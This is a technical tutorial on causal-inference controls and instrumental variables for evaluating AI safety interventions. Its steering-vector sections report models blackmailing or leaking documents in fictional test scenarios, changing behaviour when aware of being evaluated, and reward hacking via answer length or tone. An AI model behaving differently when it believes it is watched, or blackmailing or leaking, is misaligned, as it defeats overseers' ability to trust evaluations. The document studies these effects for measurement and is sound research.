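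The analyst can also subtract one difference from the other, which gives 0.8 − 7.2 = −6.4 points. This is the filter's effect on the conversations it filtered. Penning de Vries and Groenwold review this method, called difference-in-differences, and state its main assumption:

```
Δ Y(0)  =  Δ N      (Δ: filtered average minus unfiltered average)
```

The confounding must be equally large for both outcomes. This condition holds here because an unfiltered reply is identical to the draft. We would have no reason to expect it to hold for almost any other control outcome, such as the length of the user's message.

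Even the assumption that the filter doesn't affect the draft may be wrong. If users see a notice that the filter is on, some of them may reword their requests, which would change the draft.

### Arithmetic as a control for refusal training

Arithmetic accuracy is a doubtful control outcome for a developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests, because refusal training updates weights that the model also uses for arithmetic. The model might lose some of what it had learned, write out fewer steps, or refuse a word problem about ammunition. A drop in accuracy could therefore be a real side effect of the training rather than a sign of bias in the comparison.

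An unchanged score might also mean little. Suppose the developer worries that the judge treats polite replies leniently. If a program marks the sums against an answer key, the judge's leniency can't affect the arithmetic score, so the control would pass whether or not the judge was biased.

A control exposure addresses this worry better. The developer could take a fixed set of harmful replies, add a polite warning to a random half, and have the judge label them all. If the warnings leave the harm unchanged, any difference in labels between the two halves comes from the judge. A warning could sometimes reduce harm, for example by deterring a reader from a dangerous step, so human raters should check this assumption on a sample.

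Negative controls are easy to confuse with several other comparisons. A baseline is the system without the component, and using one requires no assumption about a null effect. A placebo takes the treatment's place in the control arm and has the same form, like the neutral prompt with matching headings in Afrasyab's clinical study. Rerunning a prompt with new random seeds measures only sampling noise. The same neutral prompt can be a placebo when the analyst compares the safety prompt with it, and a negative control exposure when the analyst compares it with no prompt and expects no difference.

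### Patient gender and paraphrases

Counterfactual prompting means changing one detail of a prompt and recording whether the model's answer changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tried it on 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model 14.9% of the time. The researchers then had another model reword one sentence of each question, keeping the meaning and changing a similar share of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads). This changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

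The paraphrase is a negative control exposure. It changes the text, as the gender swap does, but should have no effect on the answer. Because an experiment of this kind has no confounding, the control reveals a non-specific effect, the model's tendency to change its answer after any edit. Yang and colleagues describe this problem as one of versions of treatment, since changing a patient's gender in a prompt also requires changing words.

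The 0.8-point excess was not significant (p = 0.27), but that doesn't prove gender had no effect. The p-value implies a 95% interval of very roughly −2 to +3 points, so gender could still account for about a fifth of the changed answers. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases, a significant difference (p = 0.038).

Yang and colleagues also re-tested a published finding that gender and writing style influence models' medical decisions. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patient descriptions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Four types of edit swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the wording uncertain or made it colourful. The study compared the effect of each edit with that of matched paraphrases on five measures of change, giving 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction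 for multiple testing, and all 5 concerned colourful wording in the smaller model.

Matching the length of the edits made a large difference. The smaller model changed 6% of its answers about managing at home when paraphrases reworded 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they reworded 60%. The researchers also tried a cruder control, an irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt. Uncertain wording changed the same model's answers 12 percentage points more often than the irrelevant sentence did, but only as often as paraphrases of matching length did.

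Rerunning the original prompt would not have been an adequate control either. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise, but only 2 of those 14 remained significant when compared with paraphrases.

A control this demanding might hide real effects, so the researchers included positive controls, cases where an effect certainly exists. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%. They also tested for a known social bias with 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would answer "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 0.6. This swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model was usually too confident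 for a shift of that size to change its choice.

The biographies also show why it is useful to test the direction of changes. In an invented example, paraphrases change 14 answers in 100, seven in each direction, while a gender edit also changes 14, but 13 of them in the same direction. The rates of change are equal, but the gender edit has a net effect of 12 answers. The re-test of the medical decisions measured only how much answers changed, so it could have missed a small, consistent bias. The researchers did test for a consistent direction of racial bias on a separate dataset about pain medication, and most of those results were null.

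The assumption that paraphrases preserve meaning can also fail. Rewording a medical case may shift its emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the control then includes some real effects of meaning, which makes the test too strict.

### Steering with unrelated sentences

Researchers often make a steering vector by taking the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sentences. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic used this method, among others, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One contrast was between a scenario presented as fiction and one presented as real. Steering made the model mention less often that it was being tested.

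The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, which Bloom runs, repeated this kind of experiment on GLM-5 in *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*. The team steered all layers at once and measured blackmail in a fictional scenario. They also used tests of mathematics and tool use to check that the model still worked properly.

Some of the vectors were controls with no connection to testing or ethics. One came from two sentences about a woman placing a book on a shelf, one with the top shelf and the other with the bottom. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, reports that this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress test awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering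 towards the top shelf led to none, and the model's output often mentioned that it was in an evaluation. Smith gives no exact rates, so it is unclear how closely the two effects matched.

Unrelated vectors still seem worth using as baselines, although Smith treats this as a reason to stop. The book vector is useful because it has an effect. It shows how much blackmail can change when the steering has nothing to do with testing, and a vector for test awareness has to change it by more than that. But because the book vector's effect goes in both directions, an analyst who averaged the results for the top and bottom shelves might get a figure near zero and conclude that unrelated steering has no effect.

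The book vector is also a less reliable null than it appears. The two sentences behind it may differ in more than the position of a book, since "top shelf" also means "high quality". Steering towards it raised stated awareness, so the vector may overlap with the model's representation of tests, which would make it partly a weak version of the real treatment. Measuring the angle between the two vectors would help test this. Smith reports that the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under test, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

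A steering experiment on automated grading shows the trouble with using just one random vector. Researchers built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from pairs of prompts, one stating that a script would check the answer and the other that a person would evaluate it. Adding the vector steers the model towards the script. A follow-up test compared it with a single random vector of the same length, in two fictional scenarios where the model could let a person die or leak documents:

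| Vector | Outcome | Vector subtracted | Vector added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Lethal action | 14% | 84% | +70 points |
| Random | Lethal action | 54% | 36% | −18 points |
| Grading | Leak | 34% | 92% | +58 points |
| Random | Leak | 94% | 48% | −46 points |

The sign of a random vector is arbitrary, so only the size of its effect matters. For leaks, the random vector's effect was 46 points, about four fifths of the grading vector's 58. If 46 is typical of random vectors, 58 is unremarkable, but if 46 was a fluke, the grading vector may be special. Testing one random vector isn't enough to tell which. The gap is wider for lethal actions, but there too nobody knows how much the effects of random vectors vary.

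### Matching the strength of a control

A control should disturb the model about as much as the treatment does. A control for a prompt edit should change a similar share of the tokens, preferably in the same part of the text. A control for a steering vector should use a vector with the same norm, applied at the same layers and token positions.

Equal length may not be enough, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match vectors on how much they change the model's predictions on neutral prompts. For a small push of strength c along a direction v,

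```
change in predictions  ≈  ½ × c² × s(v)
```

where s(v) is the model's sensitivity to that direction. If the model is 100 times as sensitive to one direction as to another, the push along the less sensitive one has to be ten times as strong to disturb the predictions equally. Luo and colleagues choose c with the neutral prompts alone, and never with the behaviour they want to test, since tuning on that behaviour could favour the treatment or the control.

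The direction of a control matters as well as its strength. Two directions are unrelated if the cosine of the angle between them is 0, and identical if it is 1. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction is almost always nearly unrelated to the one being tested. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a direction linked to declining to answer. In one model, its random controls had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with that direction and produced no clear systematic change in how often the model abstained. The paper concludes that the orientation of its vector explains the effect. The control is evidence against the idea that any vector of the same length would have the same effect, though it rests on a single generation run. It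 doesn't show whether another meaningful direction, like the one about bookshelves, would also change abstention.

### Testing against a distribution of controls

With many controls, an analyst can ask how often an irrelevant treatment does as well as the real one. If B is the number of controls and k is the number with an effect at least as large as the treatment's,

```
p  =  (k + 1) / (B + 1)
```

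With a single control, p can never be lower than 1/2, even if the treatment has a huge effect and the control has none. It takes at least 19 controls to reach 0.05. Huang's 1,000 random sets of attention heads allowed a p-value as low as 1/1,001. The formula is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, the real treatment would be one more draw from the same set as the controls.

Luo and colleagues first used too few controls to reach their significance threshold of 0.01. They compared a vector against three families of controls, and correcting for three tests multiplies the smallest p-value by three. With 100 controls per family, the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. They then used 320 per family, which lowered that minimum to 3/321, or about 0.009.

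Their vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B prefer truthful answers to ones that flatter the user. They had built it by averaging the differences in activations between paired examples of the two. It raised the score for truthful answers by 4.23, and all the controls disturbed neutral predictions equally:

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the vector | Spread of cosines with the vector |
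|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Same pairs, with signs flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The vector easily beat random directions, the usual control in steering studies. Against the sign-flipped family, its p-value was 5/321, or 0.016, which was above the threshold the researchers had set in advance but below the more usual 0.05.

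Flipping signs is a clever control because it keeps the examples and the whole procedure but scrambles which answer in each pair counts as truthful. But it doesn't fully remove the treatment. If all the differences pointed the same way, any random choice of signs would, after rescaling, give back the original vector or its reverse. Adding more pairs doesn't fix this. About a quarter of the sign-flipped controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, which makes them close to being copies of the treatment. Luo and colleagues say that this doesn't invalidate the p-value but does limit what the comparison can distinguish, and they recommend publishing the cosines alongside it.

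A stricter test used the seventh-lowest effect among 128 questions to check whether steering backfired on some of them. The vector did not beat any of the three families on this test. Since nobody had measured how often the test would detect a real improvement, the result is weak evidence against the vector. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed the full set of tests in two models, so passing is at least possible.

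### Failed and passed controls

A failed control means that something other than the effect of interest can produce a difference in this design. In logs, that may be confounding, but Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that it can equally be measurement error, missing data or conditioning on a collider. They also warn that the bias in the main comparison may be too small to matter. A failure is therefore a reason to look for the cause, but it rarely justifies discarding the estimate at once.

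A passed control is harder to interpret than a failed one. Suppose the share of users who want harmful content is 30 percentage points higher in one group than in the other, and that this intent raises the chance of a harmful reply by 18 points but the control outcome by only 1 point. The comparison is then biased by 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 points, while the control differs between the groups by only 0.3 points, which most samples would be too small to detect. Two biases might also cancel in the control but not in the real outcome. Falsification tests for instruments rely on the same reasoning and have the same weakness.

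In steering experiments, a vector can beat random controls without representing the concept it is named after. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions that asked a model to judge behaviour as A (taboo), B (normal) or C (expected). Steering with these vectors moved the model's scores towards the intended answer by 4.63 more than the average effect of five random vectors of the same length. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. Steering still moved the scores by 3.00 towards the originally correct letter, but by −0.33 towards the intended meaning, so on this dataset the vectors mostly controlled the choice of letter.

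Exposing the problem required a control aimed at a specific rival explanation. More random vectors would not have exposed it, because a random vector carries no particular information about letters or meaning. Vectors for another dataset of moral judgements followed the meaning more than the letter, so the pattern isn't universal. Subtracting the average of the five random effects also hides how much they varied, and the GLM-5 result suggests that they can vary widely.

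The automated grading vector had a similar flaw. Its prompts changed both who would grade the answer and whether the grader would reward correctness or general quality. The follow-up test separated these two components and removed their overlap. Leaks rose only from 82% when the grader's identity component was subtracted to 90% when it was added, compared with a rise from 38% to 92% for the grading criterion component. At least for leaks, "steering towards an automated grader" appears to misdescribe the treatment.

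### Correcting bias with two controls

Proximal inference uses both a negative control exposure and a negative control outcome to correct for an unmeasured confounder. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen published a general identification result for it in 2018. Penning de Vries and Groenwold call this method the double-negative control approach.

Take again the case in which customers who want harmful content are more likely to switch the filter off. Their intent, U, is not in the logs. The logs do record whether a customer opted out of sharing data for research (Z), and whether the customer broke the rules in the month before the filter existed (N). Intent may influence both, but opting out shouldn't affect harm and the filter can't affect the past. Here are invented figures for 100,000 conversations:

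| Filter | Opted out of research | Conversations | Earlier violation (N) | Harmful reply (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | 20,000 | 20% | 6.5% |
| Off | Yes | 10,000 | 40% | 15.5% |
| On | No | 60,000 | 12% | 1.45% |
| On | Yes | 10,000 | 28% | 5.05% |

The raw harm rates are 9.5% without the filter and 2.0% with it, a difference of −7.5 points. Much of that comes from intent.

Among unfiltered conversations, the customers who opted out have 20 points more earlier violations and 9 points more harm. Opting out causes neither, so both gaps must reflect intent, and each point of earlier violations goes with 0.45 points of harm. Across all conversations, 18% come from customers with an earlier violation. The analyst uses the slope to work out what the harm rate would be at that overall level, then does the same for filtered conversations:

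```
filter off:   6.5   +  0.45  × (18 − 20)  =  5.6%
filter on:    1.45  +  0.225 × (18 − 12)  =  2.8%
```

The corrected effect is −2.8 points, which is the true value in this example, where a fifth of conversations come from customers who want harmful content and the filter halves everyone's risk.

For variables with more values, a function h takes the place of the straight line. The analyst looks for an h that satisfies the first equation for every z, then uses it in the second:

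```
E[Y | A = a, Z = z]  =  Σ h(n, a) P(N = n | A = a, Z = z)
E[Y(a)]              =  Σ h(n, a) P(N = n)
```

This requires that U and any measured variables together account for all the confounding. Z must be independent of Y given U and the treatment A, and N must be independent of A and Z given U. The last condition would fail if staff forced the filter on for customers with earlier violations.

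The method also needs a completeness condition, meaning that the control exposure must carry enough information about the hidden confounder. Formally, for each treatment a and any function g,

```
if E[g(U) | A = a, Z = z] = 0 for every z, then g(U) = 0
```

In the example, completeness would fail if customers who opted out were no more likely than others with the same filter setting to want harmful content. The two groups would have equal rates of earlier violations, and the slope would be zero divided by zero. If the rates were close but not equal, small sampling errors would change the slope greatly. Completeness would also fail if there were three kinds of intent, such as curious, careless and malicious, because a yes-or-no variable can't separate three groups. The control outcome needs enough values too, or there may be no function h that works. An analyst can check whether earlier violations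 vary with opting out, but can't tell from the logs how many kinds of intent there are.

Small violations of the other assumptions can also matter. Suppose the service gives customers who opted out an older model, which raises their harm rate by 3 points without the filter and 1.5 points with it. The true effect of the filter is −3.1 points, but the method estimates −1.9. Because such errors can be large, Penning de Vries and Groenwold suggest that weaker conditions that are easy to verify may sometimes be better, even if they yield only a range of possible effects.

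## Instrumental variables

Proximal inference handles a hidden confounder by using two variables associated with it. Another approach is to use only the variation in the treatment that is unrelated to the confounder. An instrument is a variable that provides this variation.

Instruments are useful when a developer can't randomise a safety component but can randomise something that makes people more likely to use it. For example, a service may be unable to force customers into a safe mode, but it can randomise which customers are offered the mode, sent a reminder or given it as the default. A threshold can also serve as an instrument, because a filter that acts on every score above 0.8 treats conversations just above and just below that score differently, even when they are nearly identical. Similarly, researchers who study internal states can't directly set a model's awareness of being tested,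 but a prompt or a steering vector may raise or lower it.

### The four conditions

Suppose the invented chat service has a safe mode with stricter replies. The service turns it on by default for a random half of its users, and anyone can change the setting. Let Z = 1 if a user's default is on, A = 1 if the user uses safe mode, and Y = 1 if the user receives a harmful reply within a month. A(z) is the user's choice under default z, and Y(z, a) is the outcome under default z and choice a.

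```
relevance       E[A(1)] ≠ E[A(0)]
independence    Z ⊥ { A(0), A(1), Y(z, a) }     for all z and a
exclusion       Y(1, a) = Y(0, a) = Y(a)        for every user
monotonicity    A(1) ≥ A(0)                     for every user
```

Relevance means that the default changes how many people use safe mode. Independence means that the two groups would, on average, have made the same choices and had the same outcomes under the same default. Assigning the default at random ensures this. Exclusion means that the default affects harm only by changing who uses safe mode. Monotonicity means that no user would use safe mode only if the default were off.

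Sheth, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *IV Co-Scientist* that data can test relevance, but researchers have to use theory, expert knowledge or a natural experiment to argue for exclusion and independence. Instruments are therefore much easier to propose than to defend. Sheth and colleagues asked five language models for instruments in five cases where later work had discredited an earlier choice, such as using rainfall to estimate the effect of economic activity on civil conflict. Three of the models (o3-mini, QwQ and Llama-3.1-70B) proposed the discredited instrument every time. Newer models may do better, but a familiar instrument is not necessarily valid.

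### The Wald ratio and the compliers

*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, working paper 1993, journal version 1996) explains what an instrument can identify. Compliers take the treatment only if the instrument encourages it. Always-takers take it and never-takers don't, whatever the instrument encourages, and defiers do the opposite of what it encourages.

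Under exclusion, the default can't change the outcome of a user whose choice it doesn't change. Always-takers and never-takers therefore drop out of the difference between the two groups:

```
E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]
    =  E[Y(A(1)) − Y(A(0))]                         independence, exclusion
    =  P(complier) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]
       −  P(defier) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | defier]
    =  P(complier) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]      monotonicity
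```

The same reasoning gives the difference in use, which economists call the first stage:

```
E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]  =  P(complier)
```

The Wald ratio is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in use. It equals the average effect among compliers, which Imbens and Angrist (1994) named the local average treatment effect.

Suppose the default raises use of safe mode from 20% to 70% and lowers the share of users who receive a harmful reply from 4.5% to 3.0%:

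```
(3.0 − 4.5) / (0.7 − 0.2)  =  −1.5 / 0.5  =  −3 points
```

With 10,000 users in each group, the 95% interval runs from about −4 to −2. These invented harm rates for each type of user would produce the result:

| Type of user | Share | Harm, default off | Harm, default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Compliers | 50% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Never-takers | 30% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
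| All | 100% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

A raw comparison would exaggerate the benefit of safe mode, because people who want harmful content turn it off. Across both groups, 1.0% of people who use safe mode receive a harmful reply, compared with 6.0% of those who don't, a difference of −5 percentage points.

The analyst can't identify individual compliers, because a user who has safe mode on under the new default might be a complier or an always-taker. But the analyst can still calculate the table's figures from the data. Anyone who turns safe mode off when the default is on must be a never-taker, and anyone who turns it on when the default is off must be an always-taker. Subtracting the shares of these two groups from the total gives the share of compliers.

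The −3 points don't measure the effect on never-takers, who account for 2.4 of the 3.0 points of harm that remain under the new default. If the service made safe mode compulsory, the result would depend mostly on them. Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky, in *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters*, propose a method for extrapolating to people whom the instrument doesn't move, but any such extrapolation needs assumptions about how the effect differs between willing and unwilling users. A developer who only wants to know whether to change the default needs neither the ratio nor the extrapolation, because the randomised comparison already measures the effect of that change, −1.5 points.

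Two-stage least squares extends the ratio to control variables X and to instruments with more than two values. The first regression predicts the treatment from the instrument, and the second relates the outcome to that prediction:

```
stage 1:   A  =  α0  +  α1 Z  +  α2 X  +  error       (gives predicted use, Â)
stage 2:   Y  =  β0  +  β1 Â  +  β2 X  +  error
```

The example has no X. The harm rate is 4.5% when predicted use is 0.2 and 3.0% when it is 0.7, so the slope β1 is again −3 percentage points.

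### Leaks and weak instruments

The service would probably tell users about the new default. If the notice says that safe mode filters dangerous advice, some people may become more careful about what they ask, even if they turn the mode off. This violates exclusion. If the notice itself lowers harm by 0.5 points on average, then only 1.0 of the 1.5 points came through safe mode, and the true effect on compliers is −1.0 / 0.5 = −2 points. In general,

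```
bias  =  average direct effect of the instrument  /  first stage
```

Here the bias is −0.5 / 0.5 = −1 point. If the service instead sends a reminder that has the same direct effect as changing the default but raises use only from 20% to 25%, the bias is −0.5 / 0.05 = −10 points. With a true complier effect of −2 points, the reminder reduces harm by 0.6 points in total, but the analyst reports an effect of −12 points.

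An instrument with a small first stage also gives noisy estimates. With 10,000 users per group, the interval around the estimate of −12 would be about ±11 points. With 200 users per group, the estimated first stage would have the wrong sign about 12% of the time, and the estimated effect could be very large in either direction. Bound, Jaeger and Baker published an influential warning about such weak instruments in 1995. A common check is the F-statistic of the first stage, which many analysts want to be at least 10. But the F-statistic measures only sampling noise. It is about 72 for the reminder with 10,000 users per group, even though the leak biases the estimate by 10 points.

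The Anderson–Rubin method gives intervals that remain valid when the first stage is weak, though it does not correct for leaks. For each possible effect β, the analyst subtracts β × A from every user's outcome and checks whether the remainder differs between the two groups. The interval contains every β for which the difference is not significant. If the instrument barely changes the treatment, the interval may have no upper or lower limit, because the data cannot rule out very large effects.

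### Randomised offers and staggered rollouts

A randomised offer or default is usually the best instrument available to a service, because randomisation ensures independence. The developer can also send both groups notices of similar length and tone, one mentioning safe mode and the other something unrelated, to reduce any effect the offer has on the outcome other than through the use of safe mode.

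Monotonicity is plausible for a default, since few people would turn on safe mode only when the default is off. It is less plausible for persuasive messages, which can annoy people into doing the opposite. de Chaisemartin (2014), in *Tolerating defiance?*, warns that without monotonicity the estimate can be negative even when the effect is positive for both compliers and defiers. The same reversal can make a protective component look harmful. Suppose a message moves 60% of users into safe mode and 10% out of it, and safe mode lowers harm by 1 point for the compliers and 8 points for the defiers:

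```
( 0.6 × (−1)  −  0.1 × (−8) ) / (0.6 − 0.1)  =  0.2 / 0.5  =  +0.4 points
```

Safe mode protects everyone whose use of it the message changes, but the estimate has the wrong sign. This could plausibly happen, because the people most irritated by a safety message may be those who would benefit most from the mode.

Staggered rollouts are less reliable instruments. A service might make a filter available in ten regions at different times and use the availability date as an instrument for whether a conversation ran with the filter. If the service chose the order at random, independence holds, but there are only ten randomised units, however many conversations the regions contain. If it started with the regions that had the most complaints, the instrument is confounded in the same way as the treatment. Exclusion can also fail, because software updates often combine several changes. If the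 app update that adds the filter also contains a new model, the estimate includes the new model's effect.

### Thresholds

Many filters act when a classifier's score exceeds a threshold. Conversations with high scores differ greatly from those with low scores, but conversations just above the threshold should closely resemble those just below it. A regression discontinuity design compares the two. The design is sharp if the threshold alone determines the treatment, and fuzzy if it only changes the treatment's probability. In a fuzzy design, being just above the threshold is an instrument, and the effect is again a Wald ratio:

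```
effect at the threshold  =  jump in the outcome  /  jump in the treatment rate
```

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this design to 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored how likely each comment was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments from the default view if they scored above one threshold, and deleted them and warned their authors if they scored above a higher one. The design was fuzzy because user reports could lead to deletions below the threshold, while other systems could exempt comments above it.

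For each thread and each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They then fitted lines on either side and gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold. A wide band contains more data but also more dissimilar comments, so they chose the width that minimised the expected error. Some of the effects of deletion were large:

| Group and later outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion (95% interval) |
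|---|---|---|
| Short threads: hidden or deleted comments | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| Short threads: all comments | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| First-time offenders: hidden or deleted comments in 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| First-time offenders: all comments and posts in 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |

In short threads, those with no more than 20 comments before the deletion, other people also broke the rules less often. A study of individual authors would have missed this interference. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no significant effect anywhere.

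After 28 days, first-time offenders still had fewer comments hidden or deleted, while the estimated effect on their overall activity had shrunk to −2.0. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting. The evidence that it didn't deter commenting is weak, because the interval for activity runs from −10.1 to +6.1, which includes a larger drop than the one in the first week.

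The treatment here is deletion together with a warning, and the comparison is with hidden comments, because comments just below the threshold for deletion were usually above the threshold for hiding. The researchers point out that deletion might have a larger effect compared with leaving comments visible. The outcome also depends on Facebook's own moderation. If people learned to word threats so that the classifier missed them, the count of hidden and deleted comments would fall without any change in rule-breaking.

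The estimate applies only to compliers at the threshold. In the chat service, it could show how replacing a borderline reply with a refusal affects what the user does next, but not the effect of refusing a plainly dangerous request. A developer would also have to check that nothing else changes at the same score, such as an alert to a human reviewer, and that users can't adjust their wording to land just below the threshold. An unusual cluster of scores there would suggest that users are doing this.

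### Document source as an instrument for perplexity

Instruments are harder to find when the treatment is a property of a text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, studied why search systems built on language models tend to rank machine-written documents above human-written ones with the same meaning. They suspected that the cause was perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity, and search systems might rank low-perplexity text higher.

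Content confounds a direct comparison, because a document's subject affects both its perplexity and its relevance to a query. The researchers had Llama-2-7B rewrite human documents, then used the source of each version, human or machine, as an instrument for perplexity:

```
source → perplexity → relevance score
content → perplexity,  content → relevance score
```

Independence is fairly plausible, since each human document has a rewritten counterpart on the same subject and human annotators checked the rewrites. Two-stage least squares gave 18 estimates, one for each of six search models on each of three datasets. Ten were significant at the 5% level, and all of these were negative, meaning that lower perplexity raised the relevance score. Two of the other eight were positive.

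The exclusion restriction is much less plausible, because rewriting can also change sentence length, clarity and the order of the material, and a search model might respond to any of these. Suppose rewriting lowers perplexity by 10 units and raises the relevance score by 2 points. The Wald ratio is then 0.2 points per unit of reduction in perplexity. If 1.5 of the 2 points came from clearer wording and the rest from lower perplexity, the true effect is 0.05 points per unit.

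An analyst can't detect this error with a single instrument. If they replaced perplexity with sentence length in the first stage, they would divide the same 2-point difference by a different number and still find a "causal effect", with similar statistical significance. The design therefore gives good evidence that a document's source affects its score, but weak evidence that perplexity is the reason.

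Wang, Dai and colleagues rewrote documents at several temperatures, so that perplexity varied while the source stayed the same. For one search model, the correlation between average perplexity and average relevance score was below −0.8 in all three datasets. Holding the source fixed removes differences between human and machine authorship, but temperature also affects word choice.

### Preference data

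Some researchers hope that instruments can correct reward models, which learn from human ratings and then guide a language model's training. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends instrumental variables against reward hacking through longer answers, bullet points or a confident tone. The paper's own graph contains this path:

```
response → surface features → estimated reward
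```

The surface features are mediators in this graph, and an instrument for the response does not remove a mediator's effect. If the instrument leads the model to write answers that are both better and longer, the estimated effect of quality will include some of the effect of length. To isolate quality, the instrument would have to leave length, formatting and tone unchanged. Loghmani's simulated headlines had a valid instrument because the equations included one, but real ratings are not guaranteed to have one.

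In 2024, Xia and colleagues proposed using the reward model as an instrument when training a language model to write less biased text. Their method weights training examples by the difference in reward between the original model's output and the altered model's. Relevance is easy to satisfy because the reward model shapes the training. Independence is harder to satisfy because human ratings can contain the same stereotypes as the text the model learned from. A difference in rewards isn't a Wald ratio, either. The weighting may be useful for training, but it doesn't identify the effect of any particular property of the replies.

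A developer who wants to know how reply length affects ratings could randomly instruct the model to limit each reply to either 100 or 300 words. The instruction would be a strong instrument, and randomization would guarantee its independence. Exclusion would hold only if the shorter replies kept the same substance, which human raters could check on a sample.

### Prompts and steering vectors

An experimenter can assign prompts and steering vectors at random, so independence is rarely a concern. Exclusion is the main problem. A prompt that mentions an evaluation may make a model more aware of being tested, but its wording can also affect refusals directly.

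Using several prompts as instruments can violate monotonicity. Suppose one prompt mentions a grader and another mentions a research laboratory. Some rollouts might become aware of the test only after the first prompt, and others only after the second. Switching from one prompt to the other then raises awareness in some rollouts and lowers it in others, so monotonicity fails even though neither prompt alone lowers awareness. Mogstad, Torgovitsky and Walters prove more generally, in *The Causal Interpretation of Two-Stage Least Squares with Multiple Instrumental Variables*, that with more than one instrument, the usual monotonicity condition can hold only if all units respond to the instruments in effectively the same way.

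Steering vectors are also hard to use as instruments because researchers often can't measure the treatment. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) writes a model's activations as a function of the prompt and a hidden attribute z, such as formality or truthfulness. Steering adds a vector v to the activations to approximate the effect of changing z. To be an instrument for z, v must change z and affect behaviour only through z. Without a measure of z, researchers can't compute the first stage, and a change in behaviour doesn't prove that z changed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes the related point that interventions with the same effect on behaviour need not correspond to one internal representation, so it studies a task with a known state. The model reads a sequence of moves and reports where they lead,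 and researchers can check whether it continues correctly from an edited state.

The first stage can also be measured when the treatment is visible in the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steers the language a model writes in, and uses random vectors of the same length as a falsification test. Such controls, like the unrelated sentences in the GLM-5 experiments, can reveal a general disturbance but are poor at detecting a leak through one specific concept.

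### A test of exclusion inside a model

Experiments on evaluation awareness often assume that an edit changes refusals only by changing awareness. Feng and colleagues provide data that test this assumption in QwQ-32B. In one comparison they steered the model away from awareness on two sets of harmful requests:

| Requests | Stated awareness | Refusals | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 14.0% → 11.0% | 31.0% → 23.1% | 2.6 |
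| SorryBench | 9.2% → 3.5% | 59.4% → 51.7% | 1.4 |

If steering affected refusal only through stated awareness, these ratios would estimate the effect of stated awareness on refusal among compliers. That effect can't exceed 1, because both variables are yes-or-no and removing one mention of a test can remove at most one refusal. Sampling error may explain some of the excess, especially on AgentHarm, where the fall in stated awareness was not significant (p = 0.073). If it doesn't explain all of it, steering must also have lowered refusals by some other path.

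The researchers' main experiment gives stronger evidence. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed in sentences that mentioned a test, and fixed the top ones at their average value elsewhere in the reasoning. They then looked at the SorryBench questions on which the model mentioned no test, both with and without this edit. Stated awareness therefore can't explain any difference in refusals on these questions.

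| Condition, 30,000 neurons | Refusals |
|---|---|
| No edit | 56.5% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 54.5% |
| Neurons linked to stated awareness | 46.4% |

The exclusion restriction therefore fails if the treatment is defined as stated awareness. The effect also grew with the size of the edit, from 0.1 points with 1,000 neurons to 3.1 with 5,000 and 10.1 with 30,000, even though there were no statements left to remove.

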